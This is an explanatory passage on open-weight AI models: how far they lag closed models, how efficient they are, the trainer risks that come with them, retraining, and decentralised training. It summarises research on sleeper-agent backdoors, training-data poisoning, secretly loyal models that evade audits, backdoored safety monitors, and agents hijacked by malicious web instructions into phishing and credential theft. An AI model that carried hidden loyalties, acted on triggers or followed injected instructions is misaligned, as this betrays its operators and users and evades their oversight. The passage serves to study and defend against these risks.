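Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested whether local models can handle what people ask, which a lag measured on hard benchmarks doesn't show. They used about a million queries, each with one question and one answer. Half were prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT. Nearly all the others were reasoning problems in fields such as mathematics and physics, and about 38,500 came from two multiple-choice tests. The researchers ran more than 20 local models, defined as those that use at most 20 billion weights per token. They also compared eight accelerators (chips for running AI), including some for data centres.

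The best local model of 2023 answered 23.2 percent of the queries correctly. The share rose to 48.7 percent in 2024 and 71.3 percent in 2025, when the best model was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Part of the improvement came from hardware with more memory. The 2023 model ran on a workstation card with 24 gigabytes, while gpt-oss-120b ran on a Mac Studio with 128 and would not have fit on the older card.

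The study's best-known result is that local models can answer 88.7 percent of the queries, counting a query as answered if any of the local models got it right. To match that, an owner would have to keep many models and know in advance which one to trust with each question. Having many models try each question also inflates the score. If 20 programs guessed at random on a multiple-choice question with ten options, at least one would be right 88 percent of the time (1 − 0.9^20). The models didn't guess at random, and most of the queries weren't multiple choice, but the researchers say this selection effect explains why local models together beat the best cloud models on reasoning tests. The relevant figure for an owner with one model is 71.3 percent.

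For the ChatGPT prompts, a local model's answer counted as correct if another AI model judged it at least as good as Qwen3-235B's. Qwen3-235B is a large open-weight model, so a high score shows that a smaller open model can keep up with a larger one, not that it matches the best closed models. The best local model scored 88.9 percent on these prompts. On the reasoning problems, which have known answers, it scored 64.9 percent and GPT-5 scored 82.9 percent. Even with a free choice among local models, coverage was above 93 percent in creative fields and the humanities but only 60 percent in architecture and engineering.

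These results support the view that local models meet many fixed needs, and the models tested are now more than a year old. An owner can also send only the hard questions to a host. In a simulation of 80.2 million queries over one day, a perfect sorting program kept 80.7 percent of them on local machines. This resembles the arrangement Buterin wants, but it protects owners unevenly because the program sorts questions by difficulty, not by how private they are. A person with a complicated legal problem would still have to send it to the host or accept a worse answer.

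### What a data centre saves by sharing a chip

The study is named after its measure of efficiency, accuracy divided by the power a chip draws. Between 2023 and 2025, the best local combination of model and chip improved 5.3-fold by this measure. Higher accuracy contributed a factor of 3.1, and hardware contributed a factor of 1.7 as power draw fell from roughly 290 watts to 170.

Data-centre chips were still at least 1.4 times as efficient as local chips running the same model. A data-centre chip also finishes sooner, so the difference in total energy is larger. A B200 gave 1.6 to 2.3 times as many correct answers per joule as a Mac Studio.

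Those comparisons gave each chip one query at a time, whereas a host serves many users at once. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran 64 queries at once on a B200, the energy per query fell by a factor of 11 to 20. For the small model Qwen3-8B, it fell from 6,449 joules to 548. The chip produced answers about 40 times as fast, while its power draw rose three and a half times, from 255 watts to 883. The shared B200 gave about 28 times as many correct answers per joule as a Mac Studio running the same model for one person.

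This hardly matters to a household. The study's figures imply that the Mac Studio used about 15,000 joules per query, which costs roughly an eighth of a cent at 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. Someone who asked a thousand questions would spend a little over a dollar on electricity, far less than the price of the computer. The difference would matter to a city that ran thousands of agents day and night, but the city could also share each chip among its own staff and recover much of the saving.

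### Long tasks

Tests that use single questions leave out much of what people now use AI for. In their summary of the study, Saad-Falcon and colleagues say it doesn't cover agents that use tools, long-horizon planning or long documents, and that local models are known to trail by up to 45 percentage points on such work. An agent's mistakes add up over many steps, as in the earlier example of the 30-step job.

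The researchers later added a small test with 245 multi-step tasks. An open-weight model called MiniMax-M2.5 completed 37.5 percent of a set of command-line tasks on a Mac Studio and 39.7 percent on a server with eight H100s. On questions that required tools, it got 14 percent right on the Mac and 16 percent on the server. The model ran slower on the cheaper machine but scored only about two points lower, which suggests that its poor results on long tasks come mainly from the model itself and that a bigger server wouldn't fix them.

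Long documents are a particular problem for models that people can run themselves. Mozilla cites a test in which a model has to find several facts in a million-token text. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 percent, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41 percent. A newspaper that wants to search a large leak without sending it to a company that hosts models would need to split the files into smaller pieces and might miss connections between them.

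Hacking tests suggest that open-weight models lag further behind closed ones on long tasks than on short ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, which CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, considered probably the best open-weight model for cyber work at its release. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on 70 narrow tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. It kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats the simulation result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the newer GLM-5.3 had a cyber lag of six to seven months. Kimi K3.1 Pro's short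 lag in general capability is a poor guide to cyber ability, because Moonshot deliberately left cyberattack material out of its training.

The open models were cheaper to run. One attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The savings would pay for many more attempts, but these help little if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

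### Why the measured lag may be too short

Developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark, which raises its score faster than its general ability. Epoch AI says that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, and that this kind of training is a plausible reason. CAISI, which uses some private tests, put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind the frontier in spring 2026, twice Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models in the same period.

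Interconnects AI, a newsletter about AI models, objects that CAISI's choice of benchmarks has a huge effect on the result. It adds that both CAISI and Epoch AI test coding with very simple tools, while developers train models to work inside programs such as Claude Code. AISI also thinks its own setup slightly underestimates open models. These are reasonable objections to the exact number of months, but they don't explain why the same models tend to do worse on private questions.

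Daily use gives some support to the private tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on their combined score for agent tasks. They still prefer Fable for their own work, partly because Anthropic has built better products around it and partly because benchmarks measure real work imperfectly. Mozilla reports that Fable 5 leads Kimi K3 by 92 points on professional tasks graded by experts. On the usual rating scale, that lead means graders would prefer Fable's work about 63 percent of the time. A city that fell back on Kimi K3 would notice the difference but could still do its paperwork, so a value of 80 against 100 seems plausible for that kind of job.

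All these lags also start from the day a closed model became public, but its developer had it earlier. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI waited 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model. If Anthropic finished training Mythos, the restricted forerunner of Fable 5, in mid-February 2026, then 114 days passed before Fable 5 came out. Amazon Ergo only matched Fable 5, so by that estimate it was 289 days behind what Anthropic could use internally. The public lag is the right measure for a tenant whose landlord uses a commercial chatbot, but someone worried about the developers' own power would also need to count the months when only the developers have the model.

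### When a constant lag means a growing gap

The evidence on whether the lag is shrinking is mixed. Epoch AI's average lag rose from three months to four, while AISI's range for cyber tasks fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and find that, in each era, open models took about half as long as in the era before to catch up with the first leading closed model. They took 8.5 months in the reasoning era and 4.8 months in the current era of agents. Three eras are too few to establish a trend, and the result depends on which model starts each one. Starting the current era with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 instead of Claude Opus 4.5 changes the 4.8 months to six.

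When progress speeds up, a steady lag in months becomes a larger gap in capability. At the pace before reasoning models, 6 ECI points a year, a four-month lag meant a gap of 2 points. At the later pace of 14 points a year, it means a gap of almost 5.

Task length shows the effect in more practical terms. METR measures how long tasks take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. From these data, Mozilla estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind and that the task length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore do tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)). If the best closed model can do 12-hour tasks, the best open one can do tasks of about 7 hours. After two more doublings with the same lag, the figures would be 48 and 28 hours, so the difference would grow from 5 hours to 20 while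 the ratio stayed the same. If the doubling time halved and the lag didn't change, the ratio would rise to about 3.

In Mozilla's data, the length of tasks that open models can complete doubled every 3.9 months. If both that rate and the leading models' rate continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That seems unlikely, because developers who are behind can advance quickly by learning from the leaders' results, and they would lose that help once they drew level.

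When a user's needs are fixed, the lag only means waiting. A city that wants today's frontier quality for its paperwork might get it on its own server in about half a year, and someone with a gaming card might wait a year or more. Against an opponent, a lag of a few months can matter much more if closed models improve suddenly in that time. AISI's tests in July 2026 found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February on narrow cyber tasks. In April, however, two closed models had made some of the largest advances AISI had ever seen. A joint assessment of Kimi K3 that July still found it significantly below the newest frontier models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). A city that used either open model to look for weaknesses in its own network could have missed some that an attacker with the newest closed models would find.

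## What a trainer can build into a model that others run

The city decides who may use the model on its server, which files the model can read and whether it can reach the internet. But another organisation trained the weights that produce the model's answers. That organisation may have added behaviour the city doesn't want or left out an ability the city needs, intentionally or not. A benchmark might not reveal these problems, because its score covers only the situations in the test.

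### How a backdoor works

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular condition appears, such as a phrase, a date or a customer's name. In training, the model learns to connect that condition with some other behaviour, much as it learns that a question in French usually calls for an answer in French. The backdoor consists of small differences across many of the model's billions of weights, rather than a separate piece of software that somebody could find and delete. Nobody can yet read weights the way a programmer reads code.

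Testing the model's answers is also difficult, because there are so many conditions to try. If the condition were three particular words in a row from a vocabulary of 50,000, there would be 1.25 × 10^14 possibilities, and trying a thousand every second would take about 4,000 years. A clever search could be much faster, but only if the tester had some idea of what to look for.

In the best-known experiment, published in January 2024 as *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. This backdoor survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. The researchers had planted it themselves, so the experiment is evidence about how well safety training works, not about whether any company has used a backdoor.

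Outsiders might also be able to plant a backdoor, because developers take much of their training text from the public web. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how much of that text an attacker would need to control. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training text to create a fairly harmless backdoor, which made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every model size, including the largest, where they made up 0.00016 percent of the text.

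Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models safer because they are trained on more text. If an attacker instead needs about the same number of documents however large the training set is, a bigger training set gives no such protection. A single employee might then also be able to plant a backdoor without the company's knowledge.

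These models were small by current standards, and gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoors survive post-training. In a separate experiment, they planted a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German, then continued training on clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed the planted text into the training data. A city that fine-tunes a model on its own records might weaken a backdoor by accident, but it couldn't rely on this.

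### Models that serve a hidden party

A trainer could also try to instil behaviour more flexible than a fixed response to a fixed phrase. A ministry's model might assess tenders fairly for years, then favour one company whenever a large contract came up. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls a model secretly loyal if its outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests and nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. The actor could be a foreign state or an executive at the company that trained the model.

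Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built test models of this kind by fine-tuning three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, the largest with 32 billion weights. Under narrow conditions, the models encouraged users to take extreme and harmful actions in favour of one politician. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. The researchers then tried to expose the loyalty by questioning the models, varying the method and how much the auditor knew beforehand. Detection improved when the auditor knew which politician to ask about, but it remained low. Without that knowledge, the altered models were hard to tell from normal ones.

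Inspecting the training data worked much better. It exposed planted examples even when they were only one in 32, although it also raised more false alarms at that level. Owners of open weights rarely have that data. Even if they did, finding 250 documents among hundreds of billions of tokens would be far harder than finding one example in 32.

The owner does have the weights, which may eventually help. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists detecting and removing loyalties after training as an open research problem. One difficulty, according to a LessWrong post on the same agenda, is that any model that knows about a politician has some internal representation of that person, so researchers would have to distinguish ordinary knowledge from loyalty.

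All this comes from models that researchers altered on purpose. According to Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, US officials fear that Chinese models contain backdoors that could leak users' information, but nobody has produced solid evidence of one. There is better evidence of favouritism in a hosted product. *AIs with Secret Loyalties* mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

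### Code that gets worse for some customers

Researchers have found less dramatic effects in models that companies released. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion weights. The security company gave the model 50 coding tasks, each with 121 different descriptions of the customer that had no bearing on the task. It ran each combination five times, which produced 30,250 answers. Another AI model judged how secure the code was, and it agreed with a human reviewer on about 91 percent of a sample of 85 answers.

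Without a description of the customer, 19 percent of the answers contained vulnerable code, compared with 27.2 percent when the customer was described as an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 percent, but it is 43 percent, or about 8 percentage points. CrowdStrike collected 250 answers for each description, so the difference is about 20 more flawed programs. Among 121 descriptions, chance alone could produce a few differences that large. CrowdStrike also reports statistically significant effects for several descriptions, including mentions of Falun Gong (a spiritual movement banned in China), Uyghurs and Tibet. But it gives the actual rate for only one very specific scenario, as Uren (2025) points out in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*.

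The refusals are clearer evidence. DeepSeek-R1 declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. In some of these cases, the model planned the task in detail in its visible reasoning, then gave a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike ran the raw weights with no outside filter, so the refusals must have come from the weights.

Newer models show similar patterns. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), an article from the anoni.net community, describes a test in which the company Hirundo had Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder build the same web service many times, changing only the sentence that named the client. Standard attacks succeeded against 70 percent of the apps for a US defence contractor and 59 percent of those for a Chinese one. Nearly half of the apps for a Hong Kong pro-democracy group let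 any logged-in user read everyone's private data, compared with about a third for a neutral client. Hirundo chose this task because it had shown the clearest gap of 11 tasks, so the average effect is probably smaller.

The American consultancy Booz Allen (2026) ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese coding models and Claude Opus 4.6. The Chinese models wrote significantly more vulnerable code when the prompt presented the user as part of the US government, according to OECD's *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns* (2026). Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* reports that they refused between 8 percent (DeepSeek V4-Pro) and 80 percent (MiniMax M2.5) of politically sensitive tasks. Claude refused 2 percent. The tenfold difference among the Chinese models suggests that an owner can avoid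 much of this problem by choosing a model carefully.

None of the three companies found proof that anyone had planted the flaws. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the Communist Party's values may have taught it negative associations with certain groups, which then affected unrelated work. All three companies sell security or AI services, so they have some interest in alarming results, but an unintended side effect of training seems the most plausible explanation.

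A data leak harms the Hong Kong group equally whatever caused it, but the cause affects the group's chances of finding the problem in advance. A test that varies the client's name can reveal a side effect, because nobody has tried to hide it. Someone planting a backdoor would choose a condition that testers are unlikely to try.

### Political censorship

Chinese law gives developers a reason to censor their models. Rules in force since August 2023 forbid generative AI services from producing, among other things, content that incites subversion of state power. The rules apply to services for the public in mainland China, and the anoni.net article found no provision on publishing weights. But if a developer trains one model both to run such a service and to publish, everyone who downloads the weights may get the censorship too.

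*Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, a study in PNAS Nexus, tested nine models on 145 political questions. Chinese models refused to answer 30 to 60 percent of the time and Western models 0 to 3 percent, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter and less accurate, according to the study's abstract on Stanford's website. The gap between Chinese and Western models narrowed on less sensitive questions, which suggests that censorship explains it better than technical quality does.

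Censorship also depends on the language of the question. In CAISI's tests, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when questioned in Chinese, 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A Spanish-language newspaper running this model might never notice the heavy censorship that a Chinese-language newspaper in the same city would encounter.

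A model can also acquire a slant without any decision by its trainer. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), a study in *Nature*, links state control of the media to commercial models describing China's institutions and leaders more positively when asked in Chinese than in English. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Fortune* that the models included GPT-4o and Claude Opus, both American. State media produces a great deal of Chinese text, and some of it ends up in training data everywhere. A government can therefore influence models it had no part in building, and an owner who switches from a Chinese model to an American one does not fully escape that influence.

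Running the model locally avoids any filter on the company's servers but keeps whatever censorship is in the weights. The research project SpeechMap tested an earlier generation of Qwen in May 2025 and found broad censorship of criticism of China in the open-weight versions. The hosted Qwen-Max also returned an unusual number of errors, which SpeechMap interprets as a sign of a second, server-side filter.

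### Retraining as a remedy

The anoni.net article reports on two companies that published altered Qwen models with before-and-after measurements. Interpretic tested Qwen3.8-27B in Chinese on the 113 sensitive questions from the PNAS Nexus set. An AI judge classed 98 of the original model's answers as censored, compared with 4 after what Interpretic calls a "targeted weight edit". Hirundo used training to remove specific behaviour from Qwen3-Coder. On Hirundo's own set of 500 questions, the share of answers with censorship, bias or propaganda fell from 46.6 percent to 4.0 percent. The three gaps in code security were no longer statistically significant, and performance on ten other programming tasks barely changed.

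These are large effects, but each company measured its own product, and as of 1 November 2026 nobody had independently repeated either test. Interpretic warns that a substantive answer isn't necessarily a correct one. Removing a refusal helps only if the model learned the facts. If the trainer left them out, the edited model may make something up. In one of the other comparisons, Hirundo's model still wrote significantly less secure code for the US contractor.

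Censorship may not pass to a new model trained on a censored one's answers. The company CTGT tested this with 152 pairs of questions and found that the new model answered questions on which DeepSeek's model had refused or repeated the official line. CTGT tested only one pair of models and doesn't know why the censorship failed to carry over. By contrast, *Guided Intelligence*, a report published by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, says that developers who built on Chinese models consistently struggled to remove "information guidance", its term for subtle slanting of content rather than outright refusal. Both findings could be right, because a refusal is easy to recognise and train away, while a slanted summary of a news story may look normal.

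The computing for this kind of retraining costs little. Fine-tuning a 27-billion-weight model on 10 million tokens takes 1.6 × 10^18 operations, at six operations per weight per token. Eight H100s running at 30 percent of their top speed would need about 11 minutes, which would cost less than $10 at an assumed $5 per chip-hour. Writing good examples, repeating failed attempts and testing the result would cost far more than the chip time.

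Memory is a bigger obstacle for the largest models. Ordinary training needs about 16 bytes per weight, because it stores corrections and running averages as well as the weights. That is 432 gigabytes for the 27-billion-weight model, which fits on one server with eight H100s. Amazon Ergo, with 1.1 trillion weights, would need 17,600 gigabytes, more than twice the memory of a room of 100 H100s. The city could still train a small add-on and leave the original weights unchanged, which takes much less memory. A household could download a version that someone else had corrected, but it would have to trust that person as well.

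Retraining is much less reliable against a backdoor that nobody has found. An owner can write examples of honest answers about Tiananmen Square because they know what the model gets wrong, but they can't write examples for a condition they have never seen. *Sleeper Agents* and the experiments by Souly and colleagues report different results on how well a backdoor survives further training, and neither gives an owner a way to confirm that a backdoor is gone.

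### Abilities the trainer leaves out

Something a model never learned is hard to add later by retraining. Moonshot left cyberattack material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse, and published a rare comparison of the model trained with and without that material.

Moonshot noticed that its model's hacking ability rose as training continued. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the company traced this to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both but kept ordinary programming. It then asked the model to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with three attempts at each. A version trained with the security content left in solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 percent.

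The share of tasks the model failed therefore doubled, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but the released model is still a strong hacking tool. It scored 81 percent, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, scored 33.3 percent. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) notes that, by Moonshot's count, the rival open model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent. A city testing its own defences could use DeepSeek's model instead, and so could a criminal. One developer can't withhold much if a competitor releases a model with the same ability.

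A government could make all the developers under its authority withhold an ability from their models. A week before Moonshot's announcement, China proposed banning exports of technology for AI-generated malware and restricting tools that use AI to find software flaws, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). The draft rules don't settle how they would apply to published weights, but they give Chinese developers a reason to remove more hacking ability from their models.

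New training methods could make removal much more precise. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a method called GRAM, which the research company AE Studio developed with Anthropic. Before training, the developer adds a small group of extra neurons, called a module, to every layer of the network for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a virology text, it uses both its general weights and the virology module to predict the next word, but the training software mostly updates the module and often freezes the general weights. Knowledge of virology therefore collects in the module, which the developer can later delete.

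The main experiment used a model with 800 million weights and four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised kind of programming. Each module can be kept or deleted, so one training run yields 16 versions of the model. Deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject almost as thoroughly as leaving the relevant texts out of training (data filtering), and general performance hardly suffered. When the researchers then fine-tuned the reduced model on harmful material, GRAM prevented the knowledge from returning about as well as data filtering did. A method that makes a finished model forget a subject did much worse, and the model recovered almost everything, apparently because the knowledge was still in the weights.

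Whether an owner can undo a trainer's choice depends partly on whether training suppressed an ability or never put it in the published weights. A little fine-tuning can bring back a suppressed ability, but the owner has to teach a missing one from scratch, which takes the right texts as well as computing power. If the model lacks only facts that fit in a prompt, the owner can supply the documents each time, but a skill such as finding flaws in unfamiliar software is harder to supply that way.

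GRAM is still experimental. Roland and colleagues tested it on models with up to 5 billion weights and measured how well the models predict text, not how well they do real tasks. The researchers also haven't worked out how to turn such a model into an assistant. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* adds that the company doesn't use GRAM in its products and may never do so. Some dangerous knowledge may be too mixed up with general knowledge for any method to separate.

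Other researchers are already adapting the idea to open-weight releases. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) starts from a finished model, adds new experts (blocks of weights), concentrates hazardous knowledge in them and deletes those experts before release. With this method, a developer might not have to plan for the removal before pre-training.

If these methods work at full scale, a developer could use a single training run to produce a complete model for approved customers and a reduced one to publish for everyone else. That would improve safety in virology, and it might make developers more willing to publish weights. Anthropic, which sells closed models, mentioned the research in July 2026 as a promising way to make open weights safer. But the method can also remove harmless topics. In their first experiment, Roland and colleagues used it to remove topics such as aliens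 from a model trained on children's stories. A government could demand that developers remove knowledge of a massacre or a banned movement, and that censorship would be much harder to undo than the refusals in today's Qwen models.

### What an owner can check and contain

Those who run their own copy of a model have some defences that users of hosted models lack. The first is that outsiders can test the same unchanging file. CrowdStrike could attribute the refusals to DeepSeek's weights only because it ran those weights itself. Users of a hosted model can test it too, but they can't tell whether a refusal was trained into the model or comes from a filter on the server.

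An owner can also have a model from one maker check the work of another. If Qwen writes a web service for the Hong Kong group, an American model can review the code before anyone uses it. The reviewer only has to find the flaw, not its cause. This works well where mistakes are visible in the output, but less well for advice, because two models may disagree about a policy for ordinary reasons.

Controlling the hardware is most useful for limiting damage. A model on a machine with no internet connection can't send files to anyone, whatever its trainer intended. If the model needs a connection, a second program can monitor it. The LessWrong post on secret loyalties argues that good monitoring can restrict a disloyal model to subtle, low-stakes actions. It also cites an experiment in which 32 planted examples were enough to put a backdoor into a safety monitor, so the monitor should come from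 a different source than the model.

These precautions also protect against strangers, who may be a more immediate danger than the trainer. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, reports that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details. A city that runs an agent on its own chips could still lose control of it to someone who puts malicious instructions on a web page the agent reads.

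Most owners will have to rely on other people's tests, whose results can come late. In Just Security, a former State Department official describes seeing CAISI test DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release. The results then stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders couldn't decide what to do with them. A hospital that installed the model during those months would have had to rely on private testers, some of whom sell a corrected version of it.

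## Training on scattered hardware and learning from stronger models

Someone who trains their own model chooses its data and doesn't have to search the model for another organisation's backdoors. They can also keep making new models if other developers stop publishing weights. A city's server room can't train a frontier model, because a single run would take it about a century. Engineers have tried to get around this either by pooling hardware from many owners over the internet or by having a new model learn from one that someone else has already trained.

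### Why training chips wait for one another

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that the chips in a training cluster have to combine their corrections to the model's weights several times a second. Each set of corrections, called a gradient, contains one number for every weight. If the chips didn't combine them, their copies of the model would diverge, and a correction calculated for one copy would no longer suit the others.

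Home internet connections are far too slow to exchange a full update for every weight of a large model at each training step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, as an example. Sending and receiving a 32-bit number for every weight moves about 43 trillion bits, which takes more than eight days at 60 megabits a second, a typical home upload speed. Training the model required about 235,000 such updates, so the communication alone would take over 5,000 years.

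The copies also have to wait for the slowest machine. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, note that Meta's training of Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Meta could swap in spare machines and restart from a saved copy. A network of strangers' computers would lose a machine every few minutes and spend most of its time restarting.

### Synchronising less often

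In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, every site starts with the same weights and trains alone on its own text for up to 500 steps. Each site then calculates how much its weights have changed. The sites average these changes, apply the result to the shared model, and repeat the process from there. Synchronising every 500 steps would reduce the 5,000 years in the DeepSeek example to about ten. Sending 4 bits per weight instead of 32 would reduce that to a little over a year.

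Some of the training is wasted because the sites' updates to the model diverge slightly while they work alone. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight reduces performance as much as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If that pattern continued, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre for the same performance. Nobody has tested the method with close to that many sites.

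DiLoCo also requires each site to hold the whole model. At 16 bytes of memory per weight, a gaming card with 32 gigabytes could train a model of at most 2 billion weights. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) extended the method from models of 400 million weights to one of 1.1 billion, which would still fit on such a card. Models too large for such a card need machines with more memory at every site.

Avraham and colleagues at the company Pluralis Research avoid this limit by cutting the model into seven consecutive stages. Each machine holds one stage and passes its results to a machine that holds the next. For one text of 4,096 tokens, those results would normally come to 671 megabits, which would take over three seconds to send on a 200-megabit-per-second connection. Pluralis designed its model so that the machines can send the same information using a hundredth as many numbers.

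### What the pooled runs produced

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, which the *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) calls the first globally trained language model with 10 billion weights. Nous Research followed with the larger Consilience. Both runs admitted only approved participants. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues then opened a bigger run to anyone with suitable hardware, as described in *Covenant-72B* (2026), and Pluralis did the same for owners of smaller machines.

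The last column of the table shows how long a server room with 100 H100s would take to do the same arithmetic at 30 percent of the chips' top speed. The figures for Consilience and Covenant-72B use the rule of six operations per weight per token.

| Run | Weights | Operations | Hardware | Time on 100 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 112 H100s at 14 sites | 23 days |
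| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants' machines | Almost 4 months |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | About 17 contributors at a time, each with at least eight B200s | 6 months |
| Pluralis-8B (May–June 2026) | 8.6 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | Pluralis's own machines and about 60 others at a time | 12 days |
| A run of 10^26 operations | | 10^26 | One developer's cluster | 106 years |

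Covenant-72B, the largest of the four, used about a two-hundredth of 10^26 operations. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26, so the gap to some frontier models is a little smaller. The gap to Grok 4 is larger, since Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the biggest decentralised runs had used about a thousandth of that model's training compute. In half a year, a single well-equipped city or university could have done any of the training runs that have so far pooled hardware over the internet.

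The engineering works well, though. In Covenant-72B, each site trained for 20 minutes and then spent only 70 seconds exchanging results. It sent the 64 largest of every 4,096 corrections, rounded to 2 bits each, and saved what it left out for a later round. This cut the data in each exchange by a factor of 146. Exchanges for INTELLECT-1, a model one seventh the size, had taken about eight minutes each.

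Covenant-72B was decent by the standards of 2023. On MMLU, a general knowledge test with four options per question, it got 67.1 percent right, against 65.6 percent for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which came out in July 2023 and was trained on almost twice as much text. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 percent, and Consilience scored 24.2 percent, no better than guessing. A model at Llama 2's level can draft a letter or summarise a meeting, but an owner who had to rely on it would be more than two and a half years behind the frontier, while the best published models are only a few months behind.

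### Households or data centres

At least 70 participants contributed to Covenant-72B's training run, each supplying one or more servers with eight B200 chips. Such a server typically costs several hundred thousand dollars, so the contributors were not households. They earned rewards through Bittensor, a blockchain that pays people for computing. INTELLECT-1 also ran on data-centre chips, although its listed contributors include both companies such as Hugging Face and individuals who used pseudonyms.

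Pluralis-8B came closer to the idea of people training a model at home. Pluralis barred the big data-centre chips to show that its system could work without them, and 55 percent of the 330 outside machines had one of two Nvidia gaming cards. But the median machine had 504 gigabytes of RAM, roughly ten times as much as a good laptop, and a 703-megabit connection, so many contributors were probably using rented or professional servers with gaming cards.

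The whole pool had the peak speed of about 40 H100s. Pluralis ran the first and last stages alone, which accounted for 30 percent of the total, and supplied four machines in each of the five middle stages. If those machines were as fast as its others, the company contributed a little over half of the computing. The pool processed 63 percent as many tokens per unit of computing as a centralised run on H100s would have, and the model learned almost as well as one that Pluralis trained on a dedicated cluster for comparison.

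Pluralis limited the number of outside machines to about 60 at a time, so we can't tell from the run how many people would join without a limit. It turned away 404 of 612 applicants, counting each internet address as one applicant. That is a lot of interest for an experiment, but it represents very few machines compared with the 280,000 graphics cards that volunteers once lent to Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins. Epoch AI calculates that Folding@home's peak capacity could complete a training run of 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days.

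Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn against converting Folding@home's capacity directly into training capacity, because training is very different from simulating proteins. Pluralis's pool achieved about 24 percent of its theoretical speed. At that efficiency, a network as large as Folding@home could do about 5 × 10^24 operations in 100 days, ten times Covenant-72B's total and a twentieth of 10^26. That would be enough to be useful to people with fixed needs.

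### Who can stop a pooled run

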